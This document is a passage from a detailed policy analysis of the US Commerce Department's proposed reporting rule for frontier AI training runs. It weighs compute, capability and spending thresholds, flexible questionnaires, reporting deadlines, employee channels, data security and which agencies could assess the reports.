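- A run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Does the developer count the lost work twice?
- A model keeps learning while customers use it. Does all of that use become training?

SIIA and CCIA wanted BIS to draw on principles for counting compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that the Forum's approach would create loopholes. The approach counts only end-to-end training and leaves out repeated computation and abandoned branches of a run, so a developer could omit much of the work behind a model.

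Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of counting compute hardly mattered, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20% disagreement over the total amounts to about seven weeks of growth. That difference matters little to an official who wants to know which models are at the frontier, but it could determine whether a company at 9.5 × 10^25 operations has a legal duty to report.

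### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accepted that the government could benefit from data on the AI industry but objected that compute is a "poor measure of AI model risk." A model trained with a huge amount of compute might pose little danger, while a more efficient model below the threshold could be far more dangerous.

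*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways developers can get more ability out of less training. They can let a finished model use more computation on each answer (inference compute), train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of its original training compute. The paper also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, whose work the Center cited, as calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

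Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Training compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with what it can do, which correlates with the risk it poses. Each correlation is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk." They defend it only as a first filter for choosing which models officials look at more closely. They think the choice of safeguards should then be based on tests of the model.

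Compute has advantages for that limited purpose. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good commercial reasons to estimate it accurately. A cloud provider can check the estimate without seeing the model. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold, without improving its methods, gets a weaker model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* take a similar view, and the latter calls such thresholds imperfect but among the best options available.

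Heim and Koessler add that a crude filter should lead only to light and provisional duties. The BIS rule largely met that condition, since a company covered by mistake would have spent only some staff time.

A mistaken exclusion is harder to correct. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody gives it the closer examination that is supposed to compensate for a crude threshold. BIS's broad questions might have covered the smaller models of companies already reporting, but they could not have reached a small company that used rented machines to train its only model, an unusually efficient one.

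### How the threshold held up

In September 2024, the month BIS proposed the rule, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1 performed better on many tasks when it had more time to think, which takes more inference compute. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in those fields.

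Epoch AI, whose count of models BIS had cited, estimated the training compute of leading models in a table that runs to mid-2025. It thought o1-mini and o3-mini had probably used less than 10^25 operations, less than a tenth of BIS's threshold.

| Model | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence in the estimate | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | No |
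| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Possibly |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | Yes |

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the 10^26 threshold. Within five months of the proposal, the threshold thus went from covering almost nothing to covering a leading model, while some highly capable small models remained well below it.

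These estimates are uncertain. When a developer does not disclose enough to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-4.5 could be above the threshold. Such estimates may become harder for outsiders to make, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. This uncertainty favors a reporting rule, because a company knows how much compute it used and BIS could have asked.

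The number of models above the threshold was also expected to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. These counts include only notable models, and later versions built on the same training run aren't counted separately. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 by the end of 2028.

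A couple of hundred models could come from fewer companies, since one developer can release several. Most of the models would be well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's central projection for 2030 puts only 11 of that year's models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. BIS would have spent much of its time reading reports on models from which it could no longer learn anything new.

BIS expected to update the threshold, but there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms allow developers to train a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips put more small companies above the threshold, and experience may show that models of a given size are harmless, which are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both pressures and recommend adding other measures as compute becomes less informative.

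BIS could not easily have fixed the problem by adding inference compute to the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that coverage would then depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself. The same weights might fall below the threshold for a quick question and above it for a week of research. The paper also notes that a weak model cannot be scaled up without limit, because more inference compute eventually stops helping unless researchers find ways to use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold laws impose no duties based on inference, and concludes that training compute remains useful for screening models during development.

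### Tested capability as the trigger

The Center for Data Innovation asked BIS to use thresholds based on performance and to adjust them as models improved. It noted that the US AI Safety Institute, also within Commerce, had just drafted guidelines that assessed risk by what models could do. The Center renewed the request in 2026, when *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposed that Congress direct the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date.

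This is the most direct way to find risky models, and it would have caught o1-mini if the tests covered the right skills. But it fits BIS's rule poorly, because BIS wanted notice of training runs up to six months before they began, when there is no model to test. A company can forecast its model's scores, but the case of Mythos suggests that developers cannot always anticipate which dangerous abilities will emerge.

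Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a second problem. If a law applies only to companies that have found a dangerous capability, companies have a reason not to look for one. CAISI could avoid this by testing the models itself, but it would first need access to them.

Another option is to define the frontier relative to the best models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. This threshold moves as models improve, so old models do not accumulate on the list. The paper acknowledges that the number of systems covered would fluctuate with the pace of progress. A developer would also need to know how its model compared with its rivals' to tell whether it had to report.

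### Company size as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would select companies rather than models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

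Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models. A developer that spends $1 billion this year will probably do so next year too, whatever method it uses to train its next model. They say a law that covers the company can also cover dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of a valuable training method, sabotage by an employee, or dozens of small models working together.

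The BIS questions were already partly about the company itself, since they covered security and staff access. But spending can also be hard to measure. The sample text covers work toward models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition," and a company's accountants could disagree with BIS for months about which projects that includes. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest spending on compute as a simpler alternative.

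The bigger weakness is that the sample text would exempt an efficient newcomer, such as a company that trained a dangerous model for $300 million. The BIS rule would have covered that company if its training run exceeded 10^26 operations. Lawmakers can combine the two tests, as California did in 2025 when it used 10^26 operations to define a frontier model and reserved its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

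BIS could have used a company test to decide whom to question, and the test would have covered the small models of large developers. To learn when a training run was about to begin, BIS would still have needed companies to report planned runs above some size, and compute is the only one of these measures that a developer can calculate for a model that does not yet exist.

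## Fixed forms or open questions: the case for flexible data collection

After a company notified BIS of a large training run, most of its remaining work would have depended on what BIS chose to ask. The Federal Register text lists four topics that BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to." BIS would also have specified the form of the answers, in instructions that it sent only after the company gave notice. This is flexible data collection, in which an agency can choose and change its questions without making a new rule.

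BIS could instead have used a fixed form, with its questions written into the rule so that companies knew them before they began to train a model. It would then have had to amend the rule to change a question. Bullock favored the open clause because he thought it would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities." Companies could object to the clause for the same reason.

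### The argument for deciding later

Bullock bases his argument on how little anyone knows. He describes AI governance as a field in its infancy, in which nearly everyone agrees that the federal government should do something but there is little agreement on what. Officials therefore cannot list the facts they will need in three years.

A list of questions can date quickly even when experts write it. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggested more than a dozen measures that BIS could ask for. One was the share of problems a model solves on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems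 during training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A rule that named the benchmark in 2024 would have needed an amendment less than two years later. METR had told BIS that new tests would supplement or replace the ones it listed.

SIIA, the trade association that objected to quarterly reports, similarly wrote that BIS would probably need to refine its questions as the technology changed. Judging from its comment, the January 2024 survey apparently covered scores on a set of general benchmarks and companies' evaluations of their models. SIIA warned that the benchmarks were imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change. A fixed form makes gaming easier because companies know years ahead which scores officials will look at.

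BIS's own timetable supports the argument that rulemaking is too slow, though Bullock does not make that argument. BIS sent out the January 2024 survey 88 days after Biden signed the executive order. It published its proposal for a permanent rule 317 days after the signing, even though most of the proposal's topics came straight from the order. OpenAI released o1 in the same month as the proposal, and a fixed form drafted that summer might well have had no question about inference compute. With open questions, BIS could have added one to the next round. However, one agency's timetable is weak evidence, and BIS may have moved slowly because the survey had already given it most of what it wanted.

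Bullock's point that agencies learn what to ask by asking is a good reason to begin with open questions, but a weaker reason to keep all of them open. After a few rounds, officials should know which questions produce useful answers and could write those into the rule. They would still need some freedom to ask about new technology.

### Where open questions could lead

Comments on the rule show how its list of questions could grow. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked BIS to consider "broader goals like transparency and accountability" and to include questions about training data and tests for bias. It hoped the answers would help officials deal with AI's effects on the economy and society.

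The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley, suggested about five pages of questions. They cover the electricity contracts for each computing cluster, the customers who rent large amounts of its capacity and the people with authority to shut it down. MIRI also wanted details of employees who had recently left a developer, especially those who had access to sensitive information.

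Many of these questions are reasonable, and several are obviously connected to security. But BIS could have adopted any of them by editing a questionnaire, provided it could relate them to national defense. Someone who supported the rule out of concern about biological weapons might later find that it also covered engineers' career moves. MIRI also hoped the information would help with "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development," which goes well beyond surveying an industry. SIIA instead wanted BIS to collect only records closely related to national defense. It argued that a large volume of data would be less useful to BIS and more expensive for companies.

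Open questions also make the cost of reporting hard to predict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the people who would have to contribute to each report, including the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models and test them, the business staff who forecast customers' demand for compute, and lawyers for all of these. A company that knows the questions in advance can have these people keep suitable records. Under the proposed rule, companies would have had to assemble these people after the questions arrived and send answers within 30 days.

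How long a company needs to answer a question depends largely on whether it already has the information. For example, METR suggested asking for the results of human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task, such as planning a biological attack, with and without a model's help. A company that has already done such a study can send the results in an afternoon, but recruiting participants and running a new study within 30 days would be very difficult. The rule refers to the "results" of testing, so a company could probably reply that it had not done a study. However, BIS was free to add topics, so it might have been able to demand one.

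Changing the questions also makes trends harder to see. Suppose BIS asks a company in April how many of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench its model can solve, and the answer is 12. In October BIS switches to a harder set of 40, and the company's new model also solves 12. The new model is better, but its score is the same. To measure the improvement, BIS would need both models' results on the same set. It would have a similar problem comparing two companies that had received different questions.

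The proposed rule did not require BIS to send every company the same questions. An administration in a dispute with one developer could have sent it 200 questions and its rivals ten, then returned that developer's answers as incomplete every two weeks. Bullock notes that companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for not complying, so they could not safely ignore even an unreasonable request.

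The June 2026 order to keep foreign nationals off Anthropic's newest models made this concern less abstract. BIS addressed the order to a single company, as Hoefer reported in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS relied on a 2018 export control law and on a regulation that lets it tell a particular person that specific exports need a license. These powers are separate from those in section 705, and BIS may have had good security reasons for using them. But BIS, which would have written the AI questionnaires, was willing to regulate one developer by letter instead of making a general rule.

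### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 is a general safeguard against burdensome federal questionnaires. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies normally publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the plan to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. OMB allows another 30 days for comments and considers whether the agency needs the information and has estimated the burden properly. If OMB approves the plan, it issues a control number valid for up to three years. The agency must return to OMB to change the questions substantially.

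Under the ordinary process, BIS would have needed at least 90 days of public comment before adding an important question. Quarterly notices are about that far apart, so a question officials thought of in April could hardly have been ready for July.

BIS planned to put the AI reports under its existing approval for industrial surveys, which, by contrast, is a generic clearance. OMB approves a family of similar surveys in advance, and the agency works out the details of each one later, usually without another round of public comment. BIS expected the AI reports to take 5,000 hours a year and said this did not require any change to the clearance's overall estimates of burden or cost.

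A generic clearance makes sense when the surveys resemble one another, because OMB can judge a standard set of questions about employment and supply chains once rather than for every industry. Most of the AI questions would have been new, so OMB's earlier judgment would have been a poor guide to whether BIS needed the answers.

Even so, the public might have been able to see the questions. The Federal Register notice directs readers to a government website where they can review earlier surveys under the same clearance, including the background materials. BIS might have posted the AI questionnaires there too, though probably after it had settled the wording. The notice gave the public little to comment on in advance. It refers readers to its request for comments for more about what BIS might collect, but that section covers the schedule, storage and thresholds, with no draft questions.

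The safeguard is also weakest for questions to a single company, because the act generally applies to identical questions for ten or more. BIS expected the rule to cover 15 companies at most, and it could have argued that a question written for one of them fell outside the act. OMB's regulations would have made that argument harder, because they treat any reporting requirement in a general rule as applying to at least ten respondents. It is unclear whether that includes an individual follow-up question.

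### A training run between two reports

Open questions help only if BIS learns about a model in time to ask them. Suppose a company has no large training runs planned when it files its notice on April 15. Five days later, its researchers find a better training method. The company immediately starts a run of 10^26 operations on a cluster at the reporting threshold, which takes 29 days and ends on May 19.

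The company's next notice is due on July 15, which is 57 days after the model is complete. If BIS sends its questions the same day, the company has until August 14 to answer them, and BIS could not require an earlier answer. By then the model would have been complete for 87 days, and the company might have been selling it for most of that time. This assumes that the company has to report a finished run, which the rule leaves unclear.

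MIRI pointed out that rapid progress makes it hard for developers to know all their activities six months ahead, though companies rarely commit 100,000 chips on five days' notice. It also worried that the schedule would encourage companies to start risky runs just after filing a report. A company that did so could wait about three months to report the run if it claimed not to have planned it earlier, and that claim might be hard to disprove. Mozilla noted that the rule does not define "planned," and asked whether the word covers an early-stage idea or a project without the resources to go ahead.

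Several groups asked BIS to require extra reports between the quarterly ones. MIRI wanted companies to notify BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they decided on a large run that was missing from their last report. Palisade Research proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defense. The Future of Life Institute proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unforeseen dual-use capabilities (Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*).

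Companies generally wanted fewer reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted them only once a year. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for them twice a year and for more time to answer questions. CCIA, the computer industry group, wanted 60 days to answer, which would move the August 14 deadline in the example to September 13.

The table shows how these proposals would apply to the same training run, assuming that twice-yearly notices are due in April and October, annual notices are due in April, and the company discovers a dangerous new ability on the day the run ends.

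| Proposal | What triggers the notice | Latest date for telling BIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS's proposed rule | Quarterly date | July 15 |
| Anthropic | Twice-yearly date | October 15 |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Annual date | April 15 of the next year |
| MIRI | Decision to start an unreported run | About April 27 |
| Palisade Research | Major improvement in capability | May 24 |
| Chaudhry | Unforeseen dual-use capability | May 26 |

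Only MIRI's proposal would reliably inform BIS during the training run, about three weeks before it ended. The deadlines proposed by Palisade Research and the Future of Life Institute start when someone notices a new ability, which could be months after training. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggested that BIS also request reports outside the quarterly schedule. This would help with a sudden breakthrough, but officials would need some hint of it before they knew to ask.

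Prompt notices of surprises would make the frequency of regular reports less important. Twice-yearly reports might then be enough for facts that change slowly, such as who holds a model's weights. Anthropic asked for reports every six months, and MIRI thought anything less frequent would be insufficient. MIRI preferred to keep the quarterly schedule and adjust it to the typical length of large training runs. It expected that faster progress might require shorter intervals, and that run length might eventually stop being a useful guide.

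The institute's request for information about past activities mattered most for the first report. Chaudhry wanted each company to summarize everything up to that date, including its safeguards, and then report changes each quarter. Otherwise, BIS might learn about a planned run without knowing how well the company had protected its existing models. The summary would have made the first report longer, but the later ones could have been short.

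### Information from employees

Officials who do not know what to ask can also learn from company employees. Palisade Research proposed a protected or anonymous channel through which employees could report safety concerns or say that their company's reports to BIS were misleading. Companies would have to tell employees about the channel and confirm that confidentiality agreements would not prevent employees from using it. IAPS wanted BIS to accept voluntary reports from third parties too.

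The Future of Life Institute gave a less adversarial reason for such a channel. Researchers can honestly disagree about what a test result means, and a company has to choose one interpretation for its report. It may choose the one that suits its plans. An employee could tell BIS about the disagreement, and BIS could then ask to see the underlying results.

Some reports would be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, and officials would find it hard to question an anonymous source. BIS could reduce this problem by using employees' reports mainly to decide what to ask the company. Protecting employees from retaliation might be harder than keeping them anonymous, because Section 705 gives BIS the power to obtain information, while a ban on retaliation may need a law from Congress. Palisade Research thought an anonymous channel would be valuable even without that protection.

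It also recommended that BIS interview employees from several teams every quarter. Section 705 allows officials to take sworn testimony, so interviews would have a firmer legal basis than a ban on retaliation. They would also reach people who had never thought of reporting anything. However, an employee BIS picks from a staff list is not anonymous, and might say little if managers knew about the interview.

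### Combining a form with open questions

The case for flexibility is stronger for tests than for basic facts. In any year, BIS would want to know how much compute a training run used and who had access to the weights, and it could ask every company for these facts in the same form. But the best test of whether a model can find software vulnerabilities may change every few months.

METR's proposal comes close to this combination. It wanted the regulation to name four subjects of testing:

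- making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use;
- finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication.

These subjects came from the executive order, and BIS had repeated them in its introduction but left them out of the regulation's text. Companies would have reported any results they had on them, while the particular tests could change.

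The form could also specify how companies describe a test but let them choose which test to use. Chaudhry asked for standard categories, including the method, the scenarios, the raw data and any results the company had excluded. He also wanted to know the testers' experience and conflicts of interest. He requested raw data because averages can hide rare but serious results. If testers succeed twice in 1,000 attempts to get a model to help with a pathogen, the average success rate is 0.2% and the median result is a failure, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

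CCIA suggested that BIS develop a standard questionnaire through an open consultation and consult again before each revision. That would make the questions more predictable and give people outside BIS a chance to object. But if every change needed a long consultation, BIS would lose much of the speed that makes open questions attractive. It could keep the long process for the permanent questions and allow a few new questions each quarter at short notice.

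OpenAI wanted to restrict how BIS used the answers as well as what it asked. According to Bullock, OpenAI's comment asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI." A limit on use would help with the fear that a routine answer might later support an order against the company. A fixed form cannot remove that fear. But OpenAI's wording seems too narrow for what BIS wanted to do. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, BIS wanted to consider whether the country should invest in countermeasures, which has little to do with keeping AI available.

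BIS could also amend the rule to loosen any limit it had set for itself. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported the quarterly reports, urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. A statute could include the limit on use, which BIS could not then remove on its own.

Expiry dates would remove questions that are no longer useful. BIS could drop each additional question after four quarters unless it explained publicly why it still needed the answer. OMB's approval already expires after at most three years, but it covers the whole survey program, so a poor question could remain through each renewal.

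Publishing the questions would let outsiders criticize them without seeing the answers. The confidentiality provision that BIS cited protects what companies submit and does not obviously apply to what BIS asks. Publication has two risks: companies could prepare for the listed tests, and an adversary might infer what worries the government from a new question about a particular pathogen. BIS could reduce both risks by publishing most questions a quarter late and withholding the few that were sensitive.

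These limits would not stop officials from singling out a company unless BIS also had to send every company the same questions. BIS would still need to ask individual developers about matters such as a security breach. The proposed rule's clarification questions, which had to concern something in the company's own answers, are a suitable model for these individual questions.

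## Keeping the information secure and being able to use it

In the Federal Register, BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The proposed rule left both questions mostly open. BIS would also have needed people who could understand what companies reported, and probably no part of the federal government had enough of them.

### What a thief would find

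Stolen reports would have helped someone plan a theft of model weights or choose a model for an attack, and the notices would have shown a rival which large training runs were coming. The reports would not have contained the weights themselves, so a thief could not have run a model from them.

Some of this information goes out of date quickly. A developer can often repair a safeguard in days, which makes a stolen test result much less useful to a thief. Redesigning a network or moving to another data center takes far longer, so the answers about security would probably stay useful the longest.

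Keeping developers' reports in one place makes it easier for a spy to steal all of them. Suppose that each of five leading developers has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that the breaches are independent. The chance that a spy gets into all five is one in 100,000. If they all report to an agency that is as secure as each of them, the spy has a 10% chance of getting all five sets of reports from the agency. For each developer, the chance that somebody steals the reported information from either the developer or the agency rises from 10% to 19%.

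These probabilities are invented, and real breaches are not independent, because companies use much of the same software. An agency could also be more secure than the companies, but it would have to be much more secure to make up for storing all their information in one place.

### What the law protects

Section 705(d) of the DPA forbids the disclosure of information that the president deems confidential or that a company has asked the government to keep confidential. BIS wrote that under its regulation 15 CFR 702.3, it would treat everything companies submitted as confidential and protected by section 705(d). Companies would therefore not have had to argue that each document was confidential.

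The president can lift this protection by determining that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. That power could be useful if the public urgently needed a warning about a model, but it might worry a company in a dispute with the administration. BIS also did not list the other agencies that would see the answers.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether the reports would be exempt. They probably would have been. One exemption covers records that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and section 705(d) is arguably such a statute. Another covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if a business keeps it private and gives it to the government under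 an assurance of privacy. BIS's promise of confidentiality looks like such an assurance.

An official who willfully violates section 705(d) faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law covering federal employees, the official also loses their job. These penalties may deter some leaks, though a leading developer's plans could be worth far more than $10,000 to a competitor. Neither law punishes an official who is fooled by a fraudulent email, and neither is likely to deter a hacker working for a foreign government.

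The confidentiality clause lapsed with the rest of section 705 in autumn 2025, and it is unclear whether the criminal penalty would have covered a leak during those weeks. The Trade Secrets Act would still have applied, but Congress could remove the doubt about the penalty by making the clause permanent.

### Email, portals and isolated computers

BIS planned to take the quarterly notices by email, though it could still have chosen a safer method for the longer answers. SIIA objected to using email for sensitive information about models. It specifically criticized encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate message, since anyone who gets into the inbox can find both.

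In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including that of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in 2024 that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft, which hosted the email, had let the hackers in. A supplier's mistake could likewise have exposed the notices sent to BIS, even if BIS had handled them all correctly.

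SIIA wanted BIS to keep the information in an isolated environment, with access controls and limits on copying data out. To collect it, SIIA suggested the portal where software makers certify their security practices to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend critical infrastructure. That would be better than an inbox, but hackers broke into a different CISA portal in January 2024. Chemical plants had used that portal to submit lists of dangerous chemicals and plans for protecting them, a close parallel to what BIS proposed. CISA said the data was encrypted and that it found no evidence the hackers took any, but it warned the plants because it could not rule out that the hackers had gained access.

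Congress had let the chemical security program expire six months before that breach. CISA could no longer require new reports, but it still held the old ones. AI reports could also outlast the policy behind them. Federal records law generally bars agencies from deleting the information they collect at will, so BIS may well still have the answers to its 2024 survey, even though the executive order behind it was revoked.

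A fully isolated store would be safer than a portal. Companies could deliver encrypted files on a physical drive, and officials could read them in a guarded room on computers with no internet connection. If each company's files had a separate key, a stolen key would open only one company's files. But a virologist at another agency who needed to see a test result would have to travel to the room.

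MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) recommended tiers of confidentiality to balance security against the need to share information. For example, BIS could let many officials know that a company planned a training run in June, and let a smaller group read a summary of the model's biology tests. Only a handful of people with security clearances would see the exact requests that got past the model's safeguards. Someone would have to sort every report into tiers, though, and a cautious official might put nearly everything in the most restricted one.

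### Collecting less, or reading it at the company

BIS could reduce the damage from a breach by holding less information. SIIA asked for strict limits on what companies had to hand over. For example, BIS could ask whether and when an independent auditor had confirmed that a company met a particular security standard, instead of asking for a description of every defense around the weights. A thief would learn almost nothing from the answer to the audit question.

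An official would not learn much either, especially about weaknesses the standard had missed. The same conflict arises with test results, because the raw data Chaudhry wanted BIS to collect would include the successful attempts, which an attacker would most want.

BIS could also have left the most sensitive documents with the companies and used its power under section 705 to inspect them there. Each company could have filed only a hash of each document, which is a short string of characters computed from its contents. Altering the document changes its hash, so inspectors could have used the hash to check that they were reading the original.

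Inspections take staff time. If three inspectors spent three days at each of 15 companies every quarter, they would use 540 working days a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs, not counting travel and preparation. They would also find it harder to compare companies unless they took detailed notes, which might themselves be worth stealing. In an emergency, officials might need a document from the company whose model had caused the problem.

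Combining written answers with inspections would probably have been safer than using written answers alone. The government would have kept basic facts in a central store and examined the details of security measures only at the company.

### From a report to a decision

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gave novices no meaningful help in making a pathogen. Officials have to receive this report, check it, interpret it, pass it on and act on it. A failure at any step wastes the work already done.

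The government needs records and security staff to notice when parts of a company's report are missing and to control who can open it. If officials spent as long reading the reports as BIS expected companies to spend preparing them, the reading would take about three full-time employees, or more if the trade groups were right that BIS's estimate was too low.

To check the answer, an agency needs computing power, access to the model, and engineers who can examine the test records or repeat the test. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains that this is slow because evaluators have to experiment to find the setup in which a model performs best. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, for instance to see whether it failed only because a question was flawed.

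Interpreting test results requires a different kind of expert. A biologist has to judge whether the test resembled the hard parts of making a pathogen and may need a security clearance to compare it with what the government knows about real weapons programs. IFP expects that agencies such as the Department of Energy would help.

Someone then has to know which officials need the result and be allowed to send it to them. This did not go smoothly with Anthropic's Mythos, which CISA still had no access to weeks after its release, according to IFP. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that it had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to stop publishing its evaluations (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Agencies can still share results privately, but only publication reaches a hospital or a water company without a contact in Washington.

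To act on a finding, the government needs lawyers and senior officials who have the authority to act and are willing to use it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order that took it offline, but that the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

Four former Commerce officials made a more serious allegation in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. One said the department's own enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that "nothing happened." The officials were anonymous, and their account concerns smuggled chips rather than AI models. If their account is right, more reports would not have helped, because the department was already ignoring information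 it had.

### Who could do this work

BIS would have received the reports, but several other bodies now collect or test similar information. The table compares their resources. The US budget figures are for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September.

| Body | Money | Staff | Legal standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS | $235 million | Fewer than 200 special agents, plus other staff | Powers under a 2018 export control law and, while it is in force, the DPA |
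| CAISI | About $15 million, including part of a loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's | No statute of its own |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025 | Enforces parts of the EU's AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Almost six times CAISI's | More than three times CAISI's | Part of a government department, without regulatory powers |
| New York's DIGIT and the Binghamton center | $55 million in donations and capital for the center | Both are new | DIGIT implements a state law; the center belongs to a public university |

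The BIS budget was 25% higher than the year before, according to ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for more funding. In *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed raising it again, to $414.2 million.

BIS has the largest budget in the table, but that does not make it the best agency to interpret the results of a biology test. It spends much of its money on export controls. Its special agents investigate smuggling, and the contact for the proposed AI rule worked in a different office, which runs industrial surveys. BIS has asked for money to hire "specialized engineers and technical experts" to assess complex technologies, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, had left the Commerce Department in 18 months, according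 to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute is closer to what such a job requires. Transformer's comparison implies that its budget is just under $90 million, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) implies about $80 million, since it puts CAISI's $10 million allocation at about an eighth of the UK figure. The institute has no power to demand information, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, so its findings can go directly to someone who can act on them.

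The EU AI Office has a firmer legal position, but only some of its staff deal with the most capable models. The Commission's count of more than 125 people included staff working on matters such as research and industrial policy.

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will oversee large developers under the state's RAISE Act from January 2027. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. Companies must publish these frameworks on their websites, so reviewing them creates little that is worth stealing. If the center spread its $55 million over five years, it would have $11 million a year, slightly more than Congress gave CAISI.

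### CAISI's changes of leadership

CAISI is the natural place in the Commerce Department to send a difficult test result, but in April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. The government needs people who understand these models, but most such people have worked for the companies it would be questioning. Those it hires may also return to the industry after reading every competitor's plans.

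The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman would serve as acting director while continuing to run CAISI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In early November CAISI still had no permanent director.

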